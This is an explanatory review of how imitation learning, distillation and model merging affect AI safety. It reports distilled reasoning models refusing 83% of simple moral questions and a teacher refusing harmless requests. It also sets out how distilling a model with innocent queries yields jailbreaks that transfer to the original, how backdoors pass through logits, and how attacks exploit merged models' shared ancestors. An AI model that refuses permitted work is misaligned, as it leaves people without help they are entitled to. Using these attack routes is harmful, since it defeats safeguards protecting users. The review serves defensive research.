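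That remedy works only if the engineer already suspects the cue. Looking for a more general one, De Haan and colleagues trained a single network that could act on any subset of its inputs. To find the best subset, they either ran the network with different subsets and compared the rewards, or asked the expert about situations where different subsets led to different actions. Asking the expert in this way took far fewer questions than DAgger, since the answers were needed only to identify which inputs mattered. Both options require information beyond the recordings, in which the brake light and the pedestrian may predict braking equally well.

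The problem persists in current robotics. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) added a small correcting network to a large robot model and trained it on moments when a human operator took over. They withheld the large model's planned action from the small network, although the obvious design would include it, because they proved that including it turns the task into ordinary behavioural cloning. The small network can cancel the planned action by copying it with the sign reversed, and must then learn the operator's entire action from a few examples. More data cannot remove this shortcut. With two hours of human data, their method raised a real robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10.0% to 53.3%.

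### Robots outside their training conditions

Many current robots use vision-language-action models, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Developers train them largely on demonstrations. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these models on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one group of ten tasks, the arm has to pick up a named object. In six of them, the object starts in the same place in all 50 standard tests, within a millimetre of its position in the training demonstrations.

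The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and changed nothing else. They kept only the new positions where a separate model succeeded at least 75% of the time, which showed that the task was possible there. The table gives results for models that carried out ten movements between observations of the scene.

| Model | Success in standard tests, % | Success with object moved, % | Failure with object moved, % |
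|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5 | 61.0 | 39.0 |
| SmolVLA | 94.3 | 36.9 | 63.1 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| π0 | 87.3 | 12.9 | 87.1 |

π0.5 and X-VLA perform almost equally on the standard tests, but X-VLA fails more than seven times as often as π0.5 when the object is moved. π0.5 did much better at the new positions when it observed the scene more often. At its default setting of 50 movements between observations, it succeeded there only 40.2% of the time. A similar change did not help X-VLA, so its failures probably come from how it chooses movements rather than how rarely it checks them.

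Further imitation sometimes reduced performance. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 on additional demonstrations of one task, all of which began with the object in its usual places. The model's success at the new positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%, but its standard score stayed at 100% and so did not show the decline.

These tests took place in simulation, but real robots show a similar weakness. *KnowDemo* (2026) reports success rates of 50–70% for versions of π0.5 on a real robot, over 20 trials per task. The robot failed when something hid the target object or when furniture was far from its position in the demonstrations. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) paired familiar simulated driving routes with versions containing unfamiliar hazards. The success rate of seven recent models fell by 22.8% on average, and some models ignored objects that were clearly visible in their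 laser sensor data.

Such failures are not inevitable for AI. Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, succeeded 99.6% of the time on selected tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting and other conditions. The model had carefully written prompts but no further training. These tests differ from the ones with moved objects, but the results suggest that a model with broader abilities can cope with changes that make many clones fail.

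### Imitating humans as a route to safe AI

Some researchers have proposed human imitation as a way to make AI safe. A system that optimizes a score may find a harmful strategy that no person would try, while a good imitator of a careful person should mostly do what that person would do. Christiano's scheme of repeated amplification and distillation starts from such an imitator. The argument is most convincing where demonstrations are plentiful, because the data then tightly limits how much the imitator can differ from the person.

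An imitator can go wrong in situations where recorded actions are sparse. One solution is for it to recognise these situations and ask the demonstrator what to do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It considers many possible models of the demonstrator and keeps those that fit the demonstrator's past choices well. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives braking 90% and swerving 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator brakes with probability 60%, swerves with probability 10% and asks for help with probability 30%.

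Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator's requests for help become rarer over time and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. Unlike DAgger's analysis, the proof does not assume that the learner can start again after a disaster. They also ran a toy simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three clients, who quit if the choices did not suit them. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in only three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a choice.

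The guarantee is much weaker than this result. The proven limit on the probability that the imitator causes a bad event falls very slowly as the demonstrator becomes less likely to cause it. For a run of 1,000 steps, the limit is below 1% only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is far below one in 10²⁰⁰. The theorem shows that such an imitator can exist, but it gives no usable safety margin for a real system. It also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models considered, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person.

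An accurate imitator would also copy the demonstrator's mistakes and bad habits, so imitation can make a system only about as safe as the people it copies. An inaccurate imitator poses a different danger, because it may copy a careful action without the reason for it. For example, an imitator that brakes when the dashboard brake light is on can look as careful in the recordings as a driver who brakes for pedestrians.

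Asking for help could catch this error. Suppose the imitator considers one model that responds to pedestrians and another that responds to the light. Both predict the same action in every recorded case, but they predict different actions when a pedestrian steps out and the light is off, so the imitator is likely to ask. If every model it considers depends on the light, they all predict that the car should keep going, and the imitator has no reason to ask. The safeguard therefore depends on whether its designers included a model based on the right reason, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows how the demonstrator decides.

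## Training a student model on a teacher's outputs

Distillation replaces the human demonstrator in behavioural cloning with another model. A model can answer millions of questions, and a developer who has its weights can also see the probability it assigned to every answer it did not give. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes the technique as transferring abilities to smaller models "with minimal performance loss". Test scores often support this, but safety properties transfer much less consistently, depending partly on how the developer sets up the training.

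### The loss and its temperature

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its standard form in 2015. Suppose an image classifier looks at a photograph of a dog and gives the scores 4 for "dog", 2 for "wolf" and 0 for "car". The usual formula turns these scores into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Hinton and colleagues first divide every score by a number *T*, called the temperature:

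*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

At a temperature of 4, the same scores give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The order has not changed, but the student now gets a clear signal that the teacher assigns a higher probability to "wolf" than to "car". An ordinary label would give only the answer, "dog".

The student computes its own probabilities, *q*, at the same temperature. Training then reduces the gap between the two sets, for which Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, give the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

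*L* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

The training program averages this divergence over many inputs. It is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Suppose a student scores the dog photograph 4 for "dog", 0 for "wolf" and 2 for "car", which ranks "car" above "wolf". The error computed from the label alone is −log 0.87, or 0.14, both for this student and for a perfect copy of the teacher. The divergence is zero for the perfect copy, but for this student it is 0.20 at a temperature of 1 and 0.06 at a temperature of 4. Higher temperatures also shrink the corrections to the weights, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by *T*², which raises the 0.06 to 0.97. Ranking the car above the wolf therefore adds almost five times as much to the loss at a temperature of 4 as at a temperature of 1.

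Language models choose among many thousands of tokens, and training a student to match the teacher's probability for every one can waste effort. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Traps and Guards* that very common tokens such as "a" and "the" accounted for a disproportionate share of the gap between teachers and students. They attribute this to small disagreements that add up, because every model gives these words a little probability even where they make no sense. Some developers therefore compare only the most probable tokens at each position.

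### Three ways to use a teacher

A developer who distils a language model has to choose what the teacher supplies and whose text the student is trained on. The table lists the main options.

| Method | Who writes the text | What the student learns from | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit distillation | The teacher, or people | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | The teacher's scores, which usually means its weights |
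| Sequence distillation | The teacher | The tokens the teacher chose | Ordinary use of the teacher |
| On-policy distillation | The student | The teacher's probabilities at each point in the student's text | A teacher that can score the student's text throughout training |

Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush introduced sequence distillation in 2016. It is often the only option for copying a commercial model, because the owner can withhold the probabilities that logit distillation needs. Logit distillation is also simplest when both models split text into the same tokens. Otherwise, the developer has to match up stretches of text before comparing the models' probabilities.

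On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to text. If a student makes a mistake in the third line of a solution to a math problem, the teacher gives its probabilities for how to continue from that point.

Many versions also reverse the divergence, to Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ). Song and Zheng illustrate the effect with a teacher whose probabilities form two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. The standard loss penalises the student for giving low probability to anything the teacher makes likely, so the student's probabilities spread over both peaks and the gap between them. With the reversed loss, the student is penalised for giving high probability to anything the teacher makes unlikely, so it covers only one peak. A language model trained with the standard loss may therefore write things its teacher never would, while the reversed loss may lose some of the teacher's variety.

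In on-policy training, the teacher scores text that it would not have produced itself, and its scores can be wrong. Zhan and colleagues collected right and wrong solutions that student models had written to the same problems, then checked which ones the teachers' probabilities favoured. A Gemma teacher with 12 billion weights favoured the wrong solution in 23% of problems in one set of mathematics questions and 27% in another. On a broad set of knowledge questions, a Qwen teacher with 32 billion weights favoured the wrong solution 65.6% of the time, and one with 8 billion weights did so 59.7% of the time. Training with such a teacher may push a student towards errors.

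The training method also affects which hidden flaws reach the student. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors transferred weakly when the student trained on the teacher's text and much more strongly when it trained on the teacher's logits. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

### Matching the score without matching the answers

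Early attempts to copy chatbots gave distillation a poor reputation. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues studied open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the models' responses, but more targeted tests showed that the models had learned ChatGPT's style far more than its accuracy. Models trained on R1's outputs later did well in competition mathematics, which requires more than style. Better base models and a large supply of worked solutions with checked answers probably both contributed.

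Training on a weak teacher's outputs can damage a strong base model. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on safety reasoning written by a model with 1.5 billion. The student's scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by 48–57%. A teacher can also be too strong for its student. Song and Zheng cite experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which improving the teacher at first helped a student of fixed size and training budget, then made it worse.

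A student that performs well may not be a close copy of its teacher. Samuel Stanton and colleagues found in 2021 that students could generalise well while often disagreeing with their teachers. This happened even when the student was large enough to match the teacher, because training did not reach the weights that would have produced a match. If a teacher and a student each answer 90% of questions correctly, they may disagree on as many as 20%, because they may get different questions wrong.

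### Parts dropped, merged and overloaded

Haskins and Adams examined the inside of a student model to see how it produced its answers. The teacher was GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model from 2019 with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student was DistilGPT2, which has six layers and 82 million weights. The task was to continue a number sequence scattered through irrelevant text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." The researchers disabled one part of a model at a time, replacing its output with its average output on scrambled inputs, and measured how much the model's preference for the right number fell. They counted a part as important if disabling it cut that preference by at least 20%.

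The identified parts explained most of the behaviour in both models. Disabling everything else reduced the preference by only about 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Disabling only these parts made both models slightly prefer a wrong number.

The student had reorganised the calculation:

- It had no counterpart to a part of the teacher that detected repeated kinds of item.
- One of its parts did the work of two in the teacher, computing the next number in the sequence.
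- It lacked a part that had pulled the teacher towards repeating the last number, so in this respect it improved on the original.
- It depended more heavily on the parts it kept. Disabling the part that recognised numbers cut performance by 33% in the teacher and 88% in the student. For the part that worked out the successor of a number, the drops were 35% and 78%.

Haskins and Adams found the same greater dependence in two other pairs, including an 8-billion-weight Llama model and its 4-billion-weight student. They attribute it to the students' smaller size, which leaves less room for backup parts, so a student as large as its teacher might not show it. The experiments show that a student can produce a similar answer through a less redundant calculation. However, they involved disabling parts of the models, which nobody does in normal use, and they do not show directly that these students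 fail more often on unusual inputs.

The researchers also devised a score for how similarly two models use their internal parts, and found that test results predicted it poorly. On the number task, GPT-2 and its student had a similarity score of 0.95, although how strongly they favored the right answer differed by 2.2 units. BERT, an older Google model, and its student differed by only 0.9 units but had a similarity score of 0.89. Someone who picks the student with the test results closest to the teacher's may therefore pick one that works less like the teacher.

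### How students lose refusals

Early work on image classifiers suggested that a student roughly inherits its teacher's protections against attacks that slightly alter a picture's pixels to make the classifier fail. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), a teacher that got 94.75% of ordinary pictures right and none of the attacked ones produced students with the same weakness. A teacher trained to resist attacks got 44.46% of attacked pictures right, and its students acquired most of that resistance. But according to later experiments in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025), even the most resistant teachers can produce students that resist attacks poorly.

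Training a language model on safe answers can make it less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three student models on its replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, on which o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each student answered unsafely.

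| Student | Before distillation, % | After training on all replies, % | After training on simple refusals only, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Gemma's rise of 16.6 percentage points and Qwen's smaller one held up when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds. Llama's rise was not statistically significant.

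The last column points to one cause. About a third of o1-mini's replies were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary examples, which are careful answers near the edge of a harmful subject, such as a measured account of a controversial historical event, rather than plain refusals. A student that sees only the text may learn to engage with dangerous subjects without learning how o1-mini decided what to leave out. When the researchers removed these replies from the training set, Llama and Qwen became safer than they had been at the start. Removing them also meant less training, which may account for part of the improvement.

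Another cause seems to be forgetting. All three students got worse at grade-school mathematics, with Llama falling from 70% to 63%, and removing the boundary examples did not fix this. Training on one narrow kind of text apparently damaged unrelated skills, and it could have damaged the students' original safety training in the same way.

If so, harmless training text should also weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 ordinary instructions to distil larger models into three smaller ones that already refused harmful requests. They combined logit distillation with standard training on the reference answers. They also fine-tuned the same students on the same answers without a teacher. For each student, the table shows the harmful-request test on which the attack success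 rate rose most after distillation.

| Student and test | Before, % | Fine-tuned without a teacher, % | Distilled, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B on SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B on HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B on HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |

For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher did about as much damage as distillation. The teacher seems to have added to the damage only for Llama. Much of what looks like a failure to inherit safety may therefore be damage that any further training is known to cause.

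The results depended heavily on the format of the training text. Chat models normally receive markers that show where each speaker's turn begins, and the results above come from training text with these markers. Without them in training, Gemma's rate after distillation was 19.2% instead of 51.4%, even though the researchers used the markers in every test. The student also learned to follow instructions less well. Budathoki and colleagues mainly blame the student's format, but the rate was just 18.3% when only the student had the markers, and the large loss appeared only when both models had them.

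### Distilled reasoning models

R1's students received no safety training after distillation. R1 itself did about as well as other leading models on most of the safety tests in *DeepSeek-R1*, but much worse on HarmBench. A student could therefore be unsafe because it learned unsafe behavior from R1, because it lost safe behavior it had before distillation, or because its training examples left out situations that call for caution.

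Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with similar models that had received only ordinary instruction training. On a set of adversarial prompts, 80% of attacks failed against the ordinary models, compared with 20% against the distilled ones. Training on reasoning can also make models refuse too often. In a separate group that developers had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning, models declined to judge 83% of simple moral questions, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary models. When they did answer, they were wrong more often, and overall accuracy fell from 59% to 26%.

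*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models, including R1 and a model distilled from it. One test measures how well a model classifies sentences that have been reworded to mislead it, for instance by judging whether a film review is favourable. R1 scored 67.2 out of 100. Distillation from R1 cut one base model's score from 56.9 to 2.6.

Deniz and colleagues blame sequence distillation, which they think makes a student overconfident by fitting it too closely to the teacher's exact text. They found that the student's internal activations on these sentences bore almost no resemblance to those of its base model. Another possible explanation is that the student often failed to give an answer in the required form, since its score dropped to 2.6 and guessing would earn a third to a half of the marks on tasks of this kind. The student was useless for the task either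 way, but a formatting failure would be easier to fix.

The refusals that remain may also be fragile. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that the first sentence of the reasoning sometimes determined whether R1's 8-billion-weight Llama student would refuse. Opening sentences with similar meanings consistently led to different outcomes. One of R1's Qwen students showed the same patterns, but in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision formed more gradually. Distillation may partly explain the difference, since a student can learn to write text that looks like deliberation without learning to use it to decide. The comparison cannot establish this, because the models differ in many other ways.

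In a method called deliberative alignment, developers try to teach a student model to reason about safety. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a written safety policy and reasons about whether a request breaks it. The student then trains on that reasoning without seeing the policy. Pathmanathan and Huang tried this with seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers behaved more safely on the training prompts, but they did not reliably produce safer students.

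The students' remaining failures seemed to be left over from their base models. When a student gave an unsafe answer, its internal activations were closer to those of its base model than when it gave a safe one. Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among eight answers to each prompt, picking the one least like the base model. Attack success fell by 28–35% on average across three tests, though general ability also fell somewhat. A careful teacher and well-chosen examples are therefore not enough for someone copying a model, because the student can keep some of its base model's behavior.

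### Protection that lasts through later training

On-policy distillation may reach those old habits better, because it corrects what the student itself writes. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* with SafeLM, a small model whose makers had built safety into its original training text by rewriting moderately unsafe documents and turning the worst ones into refusals or educational articles. Shang and colleagues distilled SafeLM into an ordinary model of the same size and gave every model the same standard safety training. They then fine-tuned each one on harmless mathematics problems, as a customer might. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded.

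| Model | Before fine-tuning, % | After fine-tuning, % |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Student corrected on its own text | 0.16 | 5.16 |
| Student trained on SafeLM's text | 0.31 | 15.47 |
| Ordinary model, no distillation | 2.58 | 14.16 |

The two students looked equally safe before fine-tuning, so a safety test straight after distillation would have missed the difference between them. After fine-tuning, the one trained on SafeLM's text was about three times as vulnerable as the other, and no safer than the model without a teacher. Both students had learned from SafeLM's full probabilities, so the difference came from whose text they were trained on or from the direction of the divergence.

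The student corrected on its own text also kept its general ability, averaging 48% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27% for SafeLM. The benefit was weaker in two larger Llama students, where attacks succeeded about 12% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 17–19% for ordinary safety training. The benefit disappeared when a fifth or more of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. Only one teacher of this kind was available, so nobody knows how general the result is.

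A student can also learn to be too cautious from its teacher. In one set-up in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), the teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and the student only 10%, so matching the teacher more closely would have made the student less useful. Training can avoid this. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the researchers altered the teacher's internal activations to make it refuse, and it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. Its student, trained on-policy, did not learn to over-refuse.

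### Jailbreaks that work on both models

A distilled copy can also make the original easier to attack. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models, taking ten answers to each prompt from every model. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest internal activations in each model and compared the two lists. In every highly similar pair, the jailbreaks that worked well on one model were a good guide to what would work on the other.

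They then made models more similar on purpose, in three experiments that trained a student on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added some of the student's own refusals so that it would not forget how to refuse, but never used the teacher's response to a harmful request. In the pair that changed most, a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, the overlap score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models' lists of 100 neighbours shared about 59 prompts, up from about 44.

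Jailbreaks that worked on the student then succeeded more often against the teacher, whether they were existing prompts or new attacks that the researchers built using the student's weights. An attacker who cannot see inside a commercial model could therefore distil it with innocent questions that would not look suspicious to its owner, develop jailbreaks on the copy and use them on the original.

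These results qualify the earlier finding that models from different base models break on different jailbreaks, because distillation across model families narrows that difference. It is therefore worth testing a student against attacks that work on its teacher, even if the two have different base models. Distillation within a family had almost no effect on similarity, probably because those models were already much alike. Angell and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on refusals trained into the weights, and recommend separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs.

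## Combining the weights of several models

Model merging arithmetically combines the weights of several related models into one model with some of the abilities of each. This often takes only minutes. A typical merge combines a chat model that refuses harmful requests with a model specialized in medicine or mathematics. The person making it hopes to keep both the refusals and the expertise, and does not need to know which weights produce either. Public model libraries now hold tens of thousands of merged models.

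Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, set out the basic method:

1. Choose a base model and two or more models that developers fine-tuned from it.
2. Subtract the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model. The resulting list of differences is that model's task vector.
3. Multiply each task vector by a scaling factor, which engineers usually choose by testing several values.
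4. Add the scaled vectors to the base model's weights.

The combined model's weights are θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …, where θ₀ is the base model's weights, each τ is a task vector and each λ is its scaling factor.

Suppose a base model has only two weights, (1.0, 1.0). Safety training raises the first by 0.4 and doesn't change the second, so its task vector is (+0.4, 0). Medical training gives the vector (−0.3, +0.5). With a scaling factor of 0.5 for both, the merged weights are 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.15 = 1.05 and 1.0 + 0 + 0.25 = 1.25. Only 0.05 of the 0.4 safety change remains, because scaling removed half of it and the medical training, which lowered the same weight, cancelled most of the rest. The merged weights are also the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights, (1.4, 1.0) and (0.7, 1.5).

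Real models have billions of weights, and most task vectors interfere with each other much less than this. When Ilharco and colleagues added pairs of task vectors from eight image-recognition tasks, the merged models kept 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy on average. The best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

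Researchers only partly understand why combining weights works. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) found that adding two task vectors roughly adds the internal features of the two fine-tuned models, but left open why adding features produces a model that is good at both tasks.

### Why the models need a common base

Averaging the weights of separately trained models usually fails, even if the models behave identically. For example, two tiny networks could both calculate *x* − *y*. In one, the first hidden unit holds *x*, the second holds *y*, and the output is the first minus the second. In the other, the first hidden unit holds *y*, the second holds *x*, and the output is the second minus the first. Averaging their weights gives two hidden units that both hold (*x* + *y*)/2 and output weights of zero, so the merged network always outputs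 zero.

The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary and depends on the random start of training. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa calculate in *Git Re-Basin* (2022) that the units in a network with three layers of 512 can be ordered in about 10³⁴⁹⁸ ways without changing what the network computes. Two separate training runs will almost never produce the same order. Fine-tuning mostly preserves the base model's order, so the same weight has a related role in every model fine-tuned from that base. Sharing a base model also matters in subliminal learning.

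Models fine-tuned from one base also stay close together. If each possible set of weights is a point on a landscape whose height is the model's error, these models tend to lie in the same low basin, and so does their average. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a limit for two models: the error of their average exceeds the mean of their errors by at most *Ld*²/8, where *d* is the distance between their weights and *L* is a limit on how sharply the landscape curves. Halving the distance therefore cuts the limit to a quarter. The limit applies only to the kind of error being measured. A merged model could predict medical text as well as the original models do and still refuse fewer harmful requests.

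Averaging the weights of several models can produce a model more accurate than the best of them. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an image model 72 times with different training settings. They then built an average one model at a time, keeping each addition only if accuracy on held-out pictures did not fall. The best single model scored 80.4% on ordinary photographs and 47.8% on five sets of unusual ones, while the averaged model scored 81.0% and 50.8%.

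To merge separately trained models, Ainsworth and colleagues first reorder one network's hidden units to match the other's, which doesn't change its behaviour, and then average the weights. On a dataset of small images, they joined two classifiers with no rise in error along the straight line between their weights, but some rise remained on the larger ImageNet dataset. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) found a much bigger loss of performance than Ainsworth and colleagues had reported, although the merged models resisted small changes to their inputs better. For now, merging models that share a common base is much safer.

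### Changes that pull in opposite directions

Several methods try to prevent the kind of cancellation in the two-weight example. The best known is TIES, which Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, built from three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by resetting its smaller changes to zero. Keeping only the largest 20% hardly affected the performance of the individual models.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and note whether the total is positive or negative.
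3. Average only the changes that have the same sign as the total, and ignore the others.

In the example, with trimming left out, safety training changes the first weight by +0.4 and medical training changes it by −0.3. The total is positive, so TIES keeps the whole +0.4 and drops the −0.3. With a scaling factor of 1, the merged weights are (1.4, 1.5). If medical training had changed the first weight by −0.5, the total would have been negative and TIES would have dropped the safety change instead. Another method, DARE, resets randomly chosen changes to zero and enlarges the others to compensate, so that fewer of them conflict.

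These methods reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. On a set of language tasks, specialists fine-tuned from the model T5-large scored an average of 88.8%. A single merged model scored an average of 59.6% with plain weight averaging, 73.5% with task arithmetic and 74.4% with TIES at its standard settings.

Because TIES favours larger changes, one safety skill can overwrite another. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned two versions of a small Gemma model. One learned to grade the harmfulness of medical requests on a four-level scale and was right 77.0% of the time. The other learned to refuse jailbreak prompts and refused 88.0% of them. When the two were merged in four different ways, the resulting models still refused 81–85% of jailbreak prompts but graded at most 12.9% of medical requests correctly.

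The two task vectors were almost perpendicular, so they did not oppose each other overall. But the refusal vector was four to five times as large in every layer, and where the two vectors' signs conflicted, its sign prevailed 73.5% of the time. The refusal vector came from far more training data, but cutting that data to match the other vector's did not fix the grading. Three of the four merges still graded at most 10.5% of requests correctly, and the fourth reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks.

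Random guessing among four grades would score about 25%, but the original Gemma model scored 0.3%. Much of the loss may therefore come from failing to answer with a grade at all, rather than from an inability to recognise harm. Testing only refusals would not have revealed the loss.

### Merging with an unsafe model

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) studied merges in which one model was much less safe than another. They gave each model 1,733 harmful prompts and used a separate classifier to count the safe answers. An automatic search tried many combinations of scaling factors and kept those that performed best on a set of questions. In one version, the set contained only specialist questions, such as biology problems. The other version also included harmful questions paired with refusals that the models had written. The table shows the results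 for TIES merges.

| Models merged | Safe answers from each model, % | Merge tuned on specialist questions, % | Merge tuned on both sets, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 and OpenBioLLM | 97.9 and 48.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral and MAmmoTH | 91.5 and 64.8 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

Including an unsafe model made the merge less safe. In two of the three cases, the merge tuned only on specialist questions was less safe than any of the models in it, so the least safe model's score is not a reliable lower limit on the merge's safety. Adding safety questions to the tuning recovered much of the lost safety without reducing specialist skill. The first merge got 73.6% of biology questions right when tuned with safety questions and 73.2% when tuned without them.

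The remedy needs at least one well-aligned model among the parts, because that is where the merged model gets its refusals. It also cannot make a merge much safer than its safest part, and in two of these cases the merge was considerably less safe than that part.

### Merging models that all refuse

Merging only safe models can prevent compliance with plain harmful requests, but the merged model may still be vulnerable to attacks that exploit weaknesses in the models' shared ancestor. Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, fine-tuned six aligned chat models, including Llama-2-7B, on ordinary tasks such as programming and mathematics, then merged the results. The merged models complied with 0.0% of plain harmful requests. An attack aimed at the shared ancestor's weaknesses succeeded 65.8% of the time on merges descended from Llama-2-7B, and 61–89% across the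 six families. The attack worked much less well on merges with a different ancestor. Hammoud and colleagues' remedy barely helped, lowering the rate for Llama-2-7B from 65.8% to 63.2%.

The two studies are compatible because they merged different models and used different tests. Hammoud and colleagues included models that often answered plain harmful requests, and their merged models did too. Zhe and colleagues included only models that refused such requests, and their merged models also refused. But refusing a plain request is different from resisting manipulation. All the models in a family can share the same weakness to manipulation, and there is no reason to expect averaging to remove it.

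*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested both properties together in 120 merges made from three aligned models. Each merge added either a mathematics skill or an "uncensored" version of the same model, whose makers had removed its refusals. The table shows how often the models answered 400 plain harmful requests.

| Base model | Before merging, % | Lowest rate with mathematics, % | Highest rate with uncensored model, % |
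|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 9 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 7 | 54 |

The apparent improvement from mathematics was mostly an error in scoring requests about copyrighted text. The third base, Mistral-7B, worsened from 48% to 51–65% with either addition. The choice of models to merge mattered far more than the choice among four merging methods, which made almost no difference.

The Qwen and Llama merges with mathematics looked about equally safe. But when Ma and colleagues tried six publicly known jailbreak templates on each request, the attacks succeeded 66–76% of the time on Qwen and 22–24% on Llama. A similar merge based on Gemma-2-9B answered only 2% of plain requests but 60% of those with templates. The unmerged Gemma model was about as vulnerable, at 64%, so the weakness existed before the merge.

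Zhe and colleagues think merging also exposes such weaknesses, because their attack worked better on the merged models than on the separate fine-tuned ones. They designed the attack for merged models, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, merging models that all refuse plain requests can still produce a model that is easy to manipulate.

### Restoring refusals by arithmetic

Merging can also make specialist models safer, since they often lose the ability to refuse harmful requests during their extra training or never learn it. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) proposed MergeAlign for such models in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. They subtracted the weights of the original Llama-3-8B from those of Meta's instruction-following version to get an alignment vector, and from those of a medical or financial specialist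 to get a domain vector. They then added both vectors to the original model at full strength.

| Test | Medicine, before, % | Medicine, after, % | Finance, before, % | Finance, after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to HH red-team prompts | 29.7 | 98.3 | 53.0 | 97.9 |
| Safe answers to BeaverTails prompts | 67.8 | 99.7 | 79.7 | 99.7 |
| Average score on specialist tasks | 61.4 | 61.3 | 74.5 | 74.1 |

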